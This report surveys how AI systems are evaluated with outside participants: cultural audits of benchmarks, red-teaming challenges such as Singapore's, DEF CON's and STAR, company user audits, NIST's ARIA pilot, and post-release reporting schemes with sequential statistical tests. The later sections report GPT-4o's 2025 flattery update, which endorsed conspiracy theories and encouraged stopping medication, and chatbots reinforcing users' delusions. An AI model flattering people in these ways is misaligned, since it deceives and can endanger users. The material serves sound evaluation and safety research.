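SimpleQA has 362 questions about places in the Global South, or 8.4% of the total. But 117 of these ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and all of them came from one contributor. Without the questions about Colombia, the share falls to 5.4%. A founding date also reflects a particular view of history, since it usually comes from a Spanish colonial record and leaves out the people who lived there before. SimpleQA accepts only questions with a single, indisputable answer, so it is unlikely to include accounts that people pass on by word of mouth or still argue about.

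Chatbot Arena uses votes instead of fixed answers, so its results depend on who votes. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 26% of internet users. Only one conversation was in Hindi.

Anyone can check these counts, but the audit's own scoring is less reliable. Zahra and colleagues rated each question for six possible cultural faults, and two raters independently scored a sample of 52 questions. Even after the raters had discussed their disagreements, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.94 for whether a question demands a single truth, but 0.44 for whether it assumes a Western point of view. It was −0.24 for the fault concerning individual heroes and −0.40 for the one concerning the treatment of the Global South. The researchers also wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral tradition, and these had far fewer faults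 than SimpleQA's. This confirms that the rubric can identify the kind of question the researchers had in mind, but it doesn't show whether the communities concerned would choose those questions.

The audit suggests asking who wrote the questions, in which languages, and what counts as correct. Samiksha does better than SimpleQA on all three, but it also makes assumptions. The pilot's 15 question writers all used chatbots regularly and 14 had studied at university, although the partner organisations often serve poor or rural people. The writers were also all between 19 and 36 years old, so the questions about caring for older relatives came from the younger generation, and no older person wrote about being cared for.

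### Cost, age and leakage

At the pilot's pay rates, writing the 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees. Having one person score one model's answers to all of them would cost 16,200 rupees, and the company would have to pay this again for every new version. The expansion's 150,000 assessments would cost 3 million rupees at the same rate. These sums leave out training, coordination and the researchers' time. Teams want model judges because of these costs, even though the judges agree only weakly with people. As a compromise, Hamna and colleagues propose that model judges do the first sorting and people check the riskiest decisions.

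The answers to local questions also go out of date, for example when the government changes a scheme. Samiksha has no stored answers, so its questions can stay in use for longer, but its raters have to know the current rules. If different people do the rating two years later, a change in the scores may reflect the new raters instead of the models.

Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. Zahra and colleagues cite a document in which Anthropic reported finding most of one benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. A leaked Samiksha question does less damage than a leaked exam question, because no answer comes with it, but a developer could still train a model on similar questions until it did well. Slides published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, advise against releasing a benchmark that people will use for important decisions. Yet a community that helped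 build a test may want to see it, and other researchers need the questions to check the results. An organiser can publish part of the set and keep the rest private.

Keeping questions secret also limits which models a team can test, because sending questions to a company's servers may reveal them. Bhat and colleagues therefore chose models they could run themselves, except for GPT-5, which meant leaving out many of the leading commercial systems that Indians use.

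Collecting new questions is the safest response to both ageing and leakage. *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for Indian languages, shows that others can use Samiksha's method to do this. Its researchers repeated the process to gather 4,399 questions, which they used to compare versions of their own model in 91,982 pairings.

### Comparing one place with another

The more closely a benchmark fits one place, the harder it is to compare its results with those from elsewhere. *Beyond the model*, from the food policy research institute IFPRI, describes this problem in farming, where most evaluations of AI advice use their own data and criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* warns against using its benchmark of questions in Indian languages to rank the languages, because the questions differ between languages. OpenAI also kept only questions that its own models had failed to answer well,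 which makes the test harder but may put those models at a disadvantage against competitors.

Samiksha has the same limitation. Its questions and raters differ between languages, so a lower average in Gujarati than in Hindi could mean worse answers, harder questions or stricter raters. The pairwise results are even less suitable for comparing languages. Bhat and colleagues convert them into Elo ratings, a system from chess that measures how players do against one another, and report that ratings were highest in Assamese. The answers in Assamese may still have been poor, because a model can earn a high rating by beating weak opponents.

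Even a single language can be spoken in several countries. Some models answered questions in Bengali as if the user lived in Bangladesh, recommending Bangladeshi payment services for an electricity bill and citing Bangladeshi labour law. This was a reasonable guess because the test didn't specify that the user was in India, and the same answers might have scored well for a user in Dhaka. Evaluators should decide in advance whether to state the user's location or reward models for asking about it.

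A company that has to compare results across places can add the same small set of questions to each local benchmark. These would be carefully translated questions that make sense everywhere, such as how to store insulin without a refrigerator. People who speak two of the languages can then rate the same answers in both, which gives some indication of whether one group of raters is stricter. The local questions remain useful for comparing models within each place.

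## Red teaming and audits by outside participants

A benchmark reveals only the faults that its questions trigger. In red teaming and user audits, outside participants write their own inputs and follow up on suspicious answers. Without careful planning, the organisers may end up with thousands of reports and no way to tell which ones matter.

### How an organised search runs

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) documents every stage of a search for cultural bias. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, ran the challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Participants tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION.

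To narrow the scope, the organisers first recruited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, with help from partner institutions in nine Asian countries. At two online workshops, the experts gave examples of bias from their own countries and voted on the kinds that mattered most there. Indian participants added caste and South Koreans added physical appearance, neither of which was on the organisers' list. Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in their country tends to work against the young.

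The instructions told participants to write as ordinary users would, because the aim was to find bias in everyday use. A question from someone unsure whether to keep employing a colleague who may soon be pregnant qualified, but a request for a story about a woman who fails at work because women are less capable did not. Participants had time to practise on the platform first, since few were AI specialists. Codenames hid which company had made each model.

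When participants thought an answer was biased, they flagged it and wrote down why. An organiser should also record the date and the exact version of the model, or engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault. These records often have a second use; IMDA, for example, planned to build benchmarks from them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats data creation as a separate stage of red teaming.

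Annotators who knew the language and culture then accepted or rejected each submission. They had half a day of training, which included borderline cases, but IMDA still found annotation the hardest part of the project. In one case, the model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a man from there who was looking for a partner. A participant flagged the answer for ignoring other regions, though many Indians do look for a partner close to home. Annotators could choose only "harmful" or "not harmful", and some would have preferred a scale.

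Finally, analysts grouped the accepted answers by type of bias and looked for recurring themes. Grouping keeps 100 reports of one fault from being counted as 100 faults. For a product team, it helps to group reports by the fix they require, and to note how many people reported each fault and how serious it is.

### What the Singapore challenge found

At the event in Singapore, participants flagged 2,209 answers and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round. They flagged another 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887. The two rounds covered English, Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, and the online round added Tamil.

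One participant asked the model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A tester who didn't know Singapore's stereotypes could easily have missed the problem.

At the event in Singapore, annotators accepted 67% of flagged answers in the regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills and other factors could have influenced the result. The percentages don't show how often the models failed, because they exclude answers that nobody flagged. Staff linked to IMDA scored the English answers, and an annotator from each country scored the rest, so stricter scoring in English could explain part of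 the gap.

The points system influenced the results too. Participants earned three points for a fault found with one prompt but only one point for a fault that took three, and they needed only one prompt for 86% of the accepted answers. Some questions also forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspects that models sometimes just pick the first option, and organisers could check this by asking the question again with the order reversed.

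IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a new round of the challenge on a different risk, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications.

### Open contests

The best-known open red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House statement *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) calls it the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

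Participants picked challenges from a board like the one on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported that a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points, while bias against a group of people earned 50. The organisers hoped that people from many backgrounds would use the models in ways the companies' own testers would not.

A large and varied crowd can still concentrate on a few subjects. Researchers at Google DeepMind later sorted 3,883 of the DEF CON conversations by subject. About 43% fell into three of 20 groups, which concerned the models' training, personal and financial data, and passwords. The contest's challenges and points probably encouraged participants to focus on these subjects.

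The organisers changed the task for their second contest. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by a prizewinner, explains that participants had to find flaws that the model card didn't mention. This rewards people for telling the developer something new instead of giving another example of a known weakness.

### A structured search

The DeepMind researchers had organised their own search much more tightly. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed chatbot for *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). Software generated separate instructions for each conversation, picking a rule that the tester should try to make the chatbot break, a type of use, such as looking for information, and how hard to push. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the software also picked a group defined by race, gender or both. Testers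 chose the topic themselves.

Two other people then used a four-point scale to judge whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their answers. When the conversation targeted a particular group, the judges normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. If the two judges' ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator with the same background read the conversation and both explanations before giving a third opinion. The researchers kept all three opinions.

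Members of the targeted group thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. For both rules together, the paper gives the outsiders' figure as 30% in the text but 39% in a table, so the often-quoted gap of 15 points is doubtful. Members objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to accept an answer because it contained a disclaimer.

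Members of the targeted group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders did in 29%, which is not a clear difference. An organiser who can recruit only a few members of a small group should therefore ask them to judge conversations first, and to test only if they have time left. This also gives the organiser more control over how much abuse the members read.

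Random assignment also let the researchers analyse combinations of race and gender. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference, but the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes or hate speech about some groups of non-white women. An open contest seldom produces enough comparable conversations to detect such a pattern.

Participants spent 3,236 hours on the project, about half of them on judging, so an organiser should plan as much time for judging as for searching. All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English, and the team couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50), partly because the instructions didn't specify whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule. A clearer rule is needed to prevent such disagreements, because an arbitrator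 can only settle them case by case.

| Exercise | Participants | Who decided what to look for | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 visitors | Organisers set challenges and participants chose among them | More than 165,000 messages |
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 experts and 308 people online | Experts helped set the categories and participants wrote the scenarios | 5,313 flagged answers, 3,222 of them accepted |
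| STAR, 2024 | 225 testers, plus judges | Software assigned the rule and the group, and testers chose the topic | 8,360 conversations, each with at least two judgements |

An open search suits a company that doesn't yet know what could go wrong. A structured search is better for comparing how a system treats different groups, but it covers only the risks on the organisers' list. A company with time for both can start with an open round and use the findings to write the instructions for a structured one.

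### User audits inside companies

Some companies ask users to look for faults as part of ordinary product work. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies who had tried this with products such as image search, translation and chatbots. After the interviews, 11 of them helped redesign a report form for auditors and plans for a developer-led audit and a user-led audit. The researchers used these drafts to get the practitioners to discuss what would go wrong.

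All 12 practitioners had started with fairness software or tests within their own teams. The software gave them overall figures but couldn't show why an output offended someone. One practitioner brought in native speakers because nobody on the development team spoke the language they were auditing. Five also wanted quotations from users to convince colleagues that a problem was real.

Six practitioners had trouble deciding which groups to recruit. One team tried to list every relevant combination of identities and lost track as the list grew. Practitioners who knew whom they wanted often couldn't reach those people because they recruited through personal contacts and previous users. An American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge labels for the sea between the two countries, which has a disputed name.

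Every practitioner used pay to motivate auditors. This is simple when the task is fixed, but in open-ended audits they didn't know whether to pay for time, discussion or ideas. One team wanted to pay for good feedback but couldn't define "good", so it gave up. Another awarded stars and ran a leaderboard, and practitioners worried that social rewards like these could further marginalise already marginalised groups. STAR avoided these problems by paying for time at or above the local living wage, so testers had no reason to rush.

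Eight practitioners wanted better ways to explain an audit's purpose, but six feared that too much guidance would send auditors where the team had already looked. One team received more critical questions after it explained the reasons for its design. Members of Google's roundtable see a list of known failures first, but they are experienced enough to question it. It may be safer to let first-time auditors explore freely and show them the known failures afterwards.

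**Drawing findings from reports.** In an audit, the one person who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who recognised a fault, so a majority vote can hide it. A company might discard the answers of someone who always disagrees in ordinary data labelling. But reading thousands of explanations is slow, and all 12 practitioners said they needed clear figures for managers and colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner, who could offer only "a complex story", that this was "distracting and counterproductive". A company could borrow STAR's solution and send a lone report, with its explanation, to another member of the same group instead of putting it to a vote.

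The practitioners also described obstacles within their organisations. Six mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and one had seen users post the worst outputs on social media instead of reporting them. Eight expected companies to favour some users' complaints over others, for example by putting researchers at a major institute ahead of a student at a community college. Another practitioner needed large-scale data to get approval for tests with marginalised groups, but no such data existed because the company had never considered these groups users. Privacy and legal constraints made it hard for all 12 to collect demographic information, and one worried about revealing too much to competitors.

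Deng and colleagues suggest using an idea from computer security to deal with the mistrust between auditors and companies. Auditors would report a fault privately, and the company would have a fixed period to repair it before the auditors could publish. For this to work, auditors need to know that the company won't take them to court. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop called for legal protection for outside evaluators. One speaker also proposed a disclosure process with adjudication, which would help when a company denies that a reported behaviour is a fault.

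All 12 practitioners worked in the United States and cared enough about the subject to have tried user audits already. Companies that have never tried them may face greater obstacles.

### Adding ordinary use

Red teamers don't behave like ordinary users, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing evaluations that observe both. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications' tasks were to plan meals, plan trips, or discuss television series without giving away the plot. Each task stood in for a more serious risk. For instance, plot spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and invented travel details represented confident false statements.

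The pilot had three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people asked whatever they wanted, then answered survey questions, including whether they would actually cook the meal or take the trip. An application broke the rules if it gave out forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it couldn't pass by refusing every request.

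NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores combine annotators' judgements with testers' answers on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because each application did a different task, but the highest score came from a different level in each row. Application B looked fairly safe when tested with fixed prompts, but it looked worse in ordinary use than in red teaming. Its risk score was 5.00 based on field testers' own answers and 3.58 based on the ratings of annotators who read the conversations. A company that relied on fixed prompts and expert judges could have missed what bothered B's users.

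NIST arranges the scores in a "measurement tree", which lets a reader trace an overall score back to the questions behind it. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels, so a good result at one level can't cancel out a bad one at another. The published scores have no margins of error. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues therefore consider such trees better suited to describing a system than to comparing it with others (*Branching Out*, 2025).

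NIST also planned to involve outsiders in more than testing. Fiscus's slides, *ARIA Community Building*, propose steering groups in which outsiders would help write the annotators' questions and the questionnaires. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise the programme held in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST had not released the results when the article appeared. The programme has continued, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run this kind of evaluation.

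### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

Suppose a chatbot gives a biased answer to 20% of questions that compare regions of a country, and to 0.1% of all other questions. If 5% of ordinary questions compare regions, about 1.1% of its answers are biased (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.011). If 90% of testers' questions compare regions, about 18% of the answers they get will be biased (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.180). The testers' figure is about 16 times as high because they ask the same chatbot more of these questions.

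Red teaming can also miss the problems that users have most often. Weidinger and colleagues compared red-teaming conversations from STAR and DEF CON with 3,165 real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. About 44% of the flagged conversations fell into two groups, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis. Only about 1% of the STAR conversations and less than 1% of the DEF CON ones did. Part of the difference arose because STAR's testers, unlike some users, couldn't upload documents. The flagged conversations are also not a random sample.

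Contests that publish only successful attempts also make it impossible to calculate how often the system failed, even for the testers themselves. The 1,335 accepted answers from Singapore could have come from 3,000 attempts or 30,000. Organisers should therefore record every attempt, including those in which the system behaved well.

The results also depend on how people judge the conversations. In NIST's pilot, annotators found a broken rule in 29% of the cases where they gave a clear answer in uncalibrated judgements, compared with 18% in calibrated judgements. Both figures combine conversations from all three levels of testing, so neither measures how often the applications fail in ordinary use.

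A company can test whether a new version is better by randomly assigning testers to the old or the new version and giving both groups the same instructions. To estimate how often the faults that red teamers found occur in ordinary use, annotators can search for them in field tests or a random sample of real conversations. If a fault is too rare to appear in such a sample, the company can use the calculation above, multiplying the failure rate for each type of question by that type's share of ordinary use. This works only if the testers' questions of each type resemble users' questions.

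## Collecting reports from people after release

Evaluators can estimate how often a fault occurs in ordinary use only if they know it exists. People discover some faults only after release, when they use the system in ways no tester tried. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of extreme flattery. The model had endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later.

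Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was funny and shocking enough to spread on social media, but many serious faults are not. They propose a permanent system, aggregated individual reporting, in which people report their own experiences with an AI system, an organisation pools the reports, and a pattern in the reports triggers action. They know of no such public system in widespread use for AI.

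### From a report to a response

The organisation running the scheme first decides which AI system it covers and who may report. A chatbot scheme could take reports from users alone or also from their friends and relatives. A scheme for a tool that writes up medical appointments could take them from patients as well as clinicians. Limiting the scheme to one system matters because existing public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about all kinds of AI, which are little help in understanding how a particular product behaves.

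A report can describe one exchange or something that developed over weeks, such as a chatbot repeatedly calling the reporter's partner a "chosen one". The form can ask for the transcript, the reporter's background, how serious the problem was and what should have happened instead. Each extra question helps the analysts but may discourage people from reporting. A report button beside the answer reaches people while they are using the product, and advertisements can also reach people who have stopped using it.

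Analysts can group reports by the kind of fault or by who reported it. One hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes medical notes, and researchers used software to sort them into clusters of similar errors, some of which could endanger patients. The organisers have to decide in advance what counts as a pattern. A statistical threshold suits questions such as whether one group has more trouble than others, but a single confirmed report should be enough for a fault that could kill someone.

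Who can respond depends on who runs the scheme.

| Who runs it | What they can do about a pattern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repair the fault or return to an earlier version | Can ignore or hide the findings |
| An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital | Warn staff, restrict use and press the supplier for changes | Sees only its own use |
| An outside body, such as a regulator or non-profit | Publish the findings or support a court case | Can't change the system and may run out of money |

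### Precedents outside AI

The closest precedent is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two American health agencies. Patients can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. A single report proves little, since people sometimes fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence. The agencies look for suspected side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate them.

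The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This helps individual customers, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to enforcement or new legislation. Academics have found troubling patterns in the same data, so the limitation comes from how the bureau uses the complaints.

Two projects have pooled people's experiences of algorithms. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, had a clearer effect,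 since its figures helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

### Does one group report more than its share?

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users and files 25 of the first 100 reports about a fault. If its members reported at the same rate as everyone else, they would file about 10, with a standard deviation of 3 (√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3). Twenty-five is five standard deviations above that, and the probability of 25 or more by chance is about 13 in a million.

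Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Members of the group may experience the fault more often, or they may be more inclined to report it. If they report the fault 2.5 times as readily as the average user, they would file 25% of the reports even if they experienced it no more often than anyone else. Differences in reporting can just as easily hide a real disparity. A group that experiences the fault 2.5 times as often as average but reports it only 40% as readily would file about ten reports in 100 and appear to have no particular problem.

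Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, account for differences in how readily groups report faults by making an explicit assumption. The evaluator sets a limit on how much more readily than average any group could plausibly report, and divides the group's over-representation among reports by that number. For example, if a group files at least 1.75 times its proportionate share of reports and reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, it experiences the fault at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4). The result depends on the assumed limit, which the reports themselves can't confirm. An evaluator with access to ordinary conversations can check it by looking for the fault in a random sample of conversations from the group and another from all users.

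### Testing as the reports arrive

The calculation for 100 reports assumes that staff planned to check only once, after exactly 100 reports. In practice, staff want to check continuously, and each check is another opportunity for a chance run of reports to cause a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use a sequential test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check.

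In one version of the test, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the group will file more than 10% of the reports. With fixed stakes, each report from the group might multiply the gambler's money by 1.9, and each report from anyone else by 0.9. If the group's true share is 10%, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average (0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1), and the probability of ever reaching 10 dollars is at most one in ten. An evaluator who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm at 10 dollars. After 25 reports from the group and 75 from others, the gambler has about 3,400 dollars (1.9²⁵ × 0.9⁷⁵), well past that threshold. The published version adjusts the stakes as reports come in, which usually makes it faster.

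Testing many groups creates more chances for error, so the target rises in proportion to the number of groups. With 29 groups, the gambler would need to reach 290 dollars for any one of them.

Another version counts the group's reports and raises the alarm when the count passes a threshold:

threshold = tβμ + C√(2.07 t ln(N(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, μ is the group's share of users, *N* is the number of groups and α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. The evaluator chooses β, the degree of over-representation that would cause concern, where 1 means any over-representation and 2 means double the group's share. Setting *C* to 0.5 gives a strict guarantee. A smaller value, √(βμ(1 − βμ)), gives a faster test whose guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports.

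With β = 1, α = 0.1 and *N* = 1, the strict threshold for the group with 25 of 100 reports is 28.5, and the approximate one is 21.1. The strict version would therefore not raise an alarm yet, but it would after about 156 reports if the group's share stayed at 25%.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Later research established that the risk was concentrated in young men. The test checked whether any of 29 groups defined by age and sex filed more than twice its share of reports, with a 10% risk of a false alarm. The table gives the number of reports the test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

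| Version of the test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate threshold | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Strict threshold | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The alarm for boys came later partly because the US regulator didn't authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. These are very small numbers of reports, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Monitoring every possible side effect would have required many more comparisons. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) describes a related method for drug-safety databases that also combines continuous checking with many comparisons.

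The second demonstration used 2019 data on 183,000 applicants to three of the largest American mortgage lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in approvals, even among financially similar applicants. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them, assuming that only rejected applicants would complain. They compared 115 combinations of race, sex and age to find groups whose members were unusually likely to be rejected despite healthy finances.

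When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report, the betting version needed an average of 638 reports to find a group that filed more than 1.2 times its share of reports. That group had such refusals at 1.70 times the average rate. When applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to report, the betting version needed 403 reports, and the group it found had a rate 1.65 times the average. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to about 16,400 and 4,600, respectively, so an evaluator should start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence accumulates.

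The approximate threshold did worse in one case. When the required over-representation was 1.6 and most complaints were unjustified, it raised the alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had wrongful refusals at only 1.05 times the average rate. These groups did file more than their share of reports, so the alarm was statistically correct, but it had little to do with the harm the researchers were looking for.

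### What three years of Reddit posts revealed

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used public Reddit posts because no AI company has published a stream of user reports on which to test these ideas. The study collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the r/ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. About half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time, so a few enthusiasts don't explain the trends.

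The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find topics rather than choosing them in advance. This type of neural network describes each text with a few features from a larger set, in this case up to four out of 128. A language model then named the features and labelled the posts. The researchers tracked how common each feature was and checked whether its trend changed around any of 12 major OpenAI releases.

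People posted less about many topics as ChatGPT became an ordinary product, but posts about using it for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to increase after GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024. These two kinds of posts came largely from different people with different concerns. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both.

To find out whether anyone could have noticed at the time, the researchers replayed the posts in order and applied a sequential test for growth in each topic. The earliest alarm about therapy came on 29 October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's flattery became a public controversy. That alarm depended on how the software had learned to recognise the topic, and the test never raised one when it used features learned only from the first 16 weeks of posts. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about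 the same time as the therapy posts, and it's unclear whether anyone would have considered that important.

More posts about therapy also don't necessarily mean more harm. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alarm in October 2024 would have been a good reason for OpenAI to have psychologists read the posts and interview some of the people who wrote them, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model was hurting anyone.

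The clearest evidence of how much these uses mattered came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In the week after the launch, 1,332 posts, or 27% of the total, were complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI's research had found that companionship and social or emotional issues accounted for only 1.9% of messages. A company that judged importance by volume of use would have underestimated how strongly people would react.

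The forum's users are a poor sample of ChatGPT users. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people post what they find new or upsetting. The study can identify a change worth investigating but can't estimate how many users it affects. It also doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the change, since OpenAI introduced other features, such as memory, at around the same time.

### Noise, campaigns and silence

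One objection to collecting reports is that many will be mistaken, trivial or dishonest. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to manipulate the results, as they do when they flood a product with bad reviews. They reply that the scheme should therefore be designed carefully, and that we can only learn how serious the problem is by running one. This is reasonable, but it gives organisers little practical guidance.

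Coordinated campaigns are a particular problem for the sequential test, which in its basic form assumes that reports arrive independently. If 15 of the group's 25 reports came from members of one online forum who had agreed to complain, the calculation would greatly overstate the evidence. Organisers can count people instead of reports, ask for a transcript and check a random sample of reports from each group. They shouldn't discard reports just because they were coordinated, since people with a real grievance also organise. Publishing running totals may encourage others to come forward, but it also makes reports less independent by influencing what people report.

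Missing reports are harder to correct for. A scheme will miss people who don't know where to report, don't have the time, or don't think anything is wrong. For example, someone whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced may be delighted with it. Accepting reports from relatives helps in this case, though not for people who live alone. Dai, Raji and colleagues point to research that estimates how reporting rates differ between groups. Correcting the data with such estimates requires outside information, and doesn't work for a group that files no reports. Organisers can look for missing groups by comparing the people who report with the user population, and then approach those groups through the panels and civil-society organisations they already work with.

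The remaining objection is that nobody may act on the findings. In spring 2025, Reddit users described people developing spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within about a week, but didn't release its update on psychosis and mania until October. The delusions were harder to fix because there was no single change to reverse. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the form of the evidence also mattered. Likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had noticed the flattery, while Reddit threads and magazine articles presented the delusions as individual stories. Pooling reports could give less visible problems the same weight, provided someone has agreed beforehand to respond.

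### Why thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are not enough

Many chatbots have buttons for rating an answer. These take a second to use, so they may attract far more responses than a form. But the company can't tell from a thumbs-down whether the answer was false, offensive or just too long, and unless it knows something about the user, it can't tell which groups have the most trouble.

The buttons also rate one answer at a time, so they can't capture a problem that develops over weeks. Relatives can't use them. Above all, they measure whether the user was pleased. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer, or to a confident one with an error they haven't noticed. Even a user who notices an error may give a high rating, as one student did in the MonitrLLM pilot. A company can keep the buttons and follow a thumbs-down with an optional question about what went wrong, but it also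 needs a separate form that people can find days later, when the consequences are clear.

### Usage data that companies have opened

Outside researchers can interpret reports much better if they also know how people normally use the system. For a long time, researchers had to rely on what companies chose to publish or on conversations users made public. The AI Observatory, a new project that Dai describes, gathers as many of these public conversations as possible into one collection.

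Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside researchers asked their own questions about people's conversations with Claude. The participants were research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered the researchers' questions for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and how common they were. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block findings for being embarrassing. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

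The method has limits for finding harm. The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check Claude's answers, which a question's wording could distort. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. Researchers should therefore always allow the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions from the results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

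To protect privacy, the system also drops any category with too few users or conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum category size substantially. A higher minimum makes sense for privacy but will hide more of the rare faults and small groups that a reporting scheme is meant to reveal. The pilot also left out business customers, and Anthropic chose partners it already knew.

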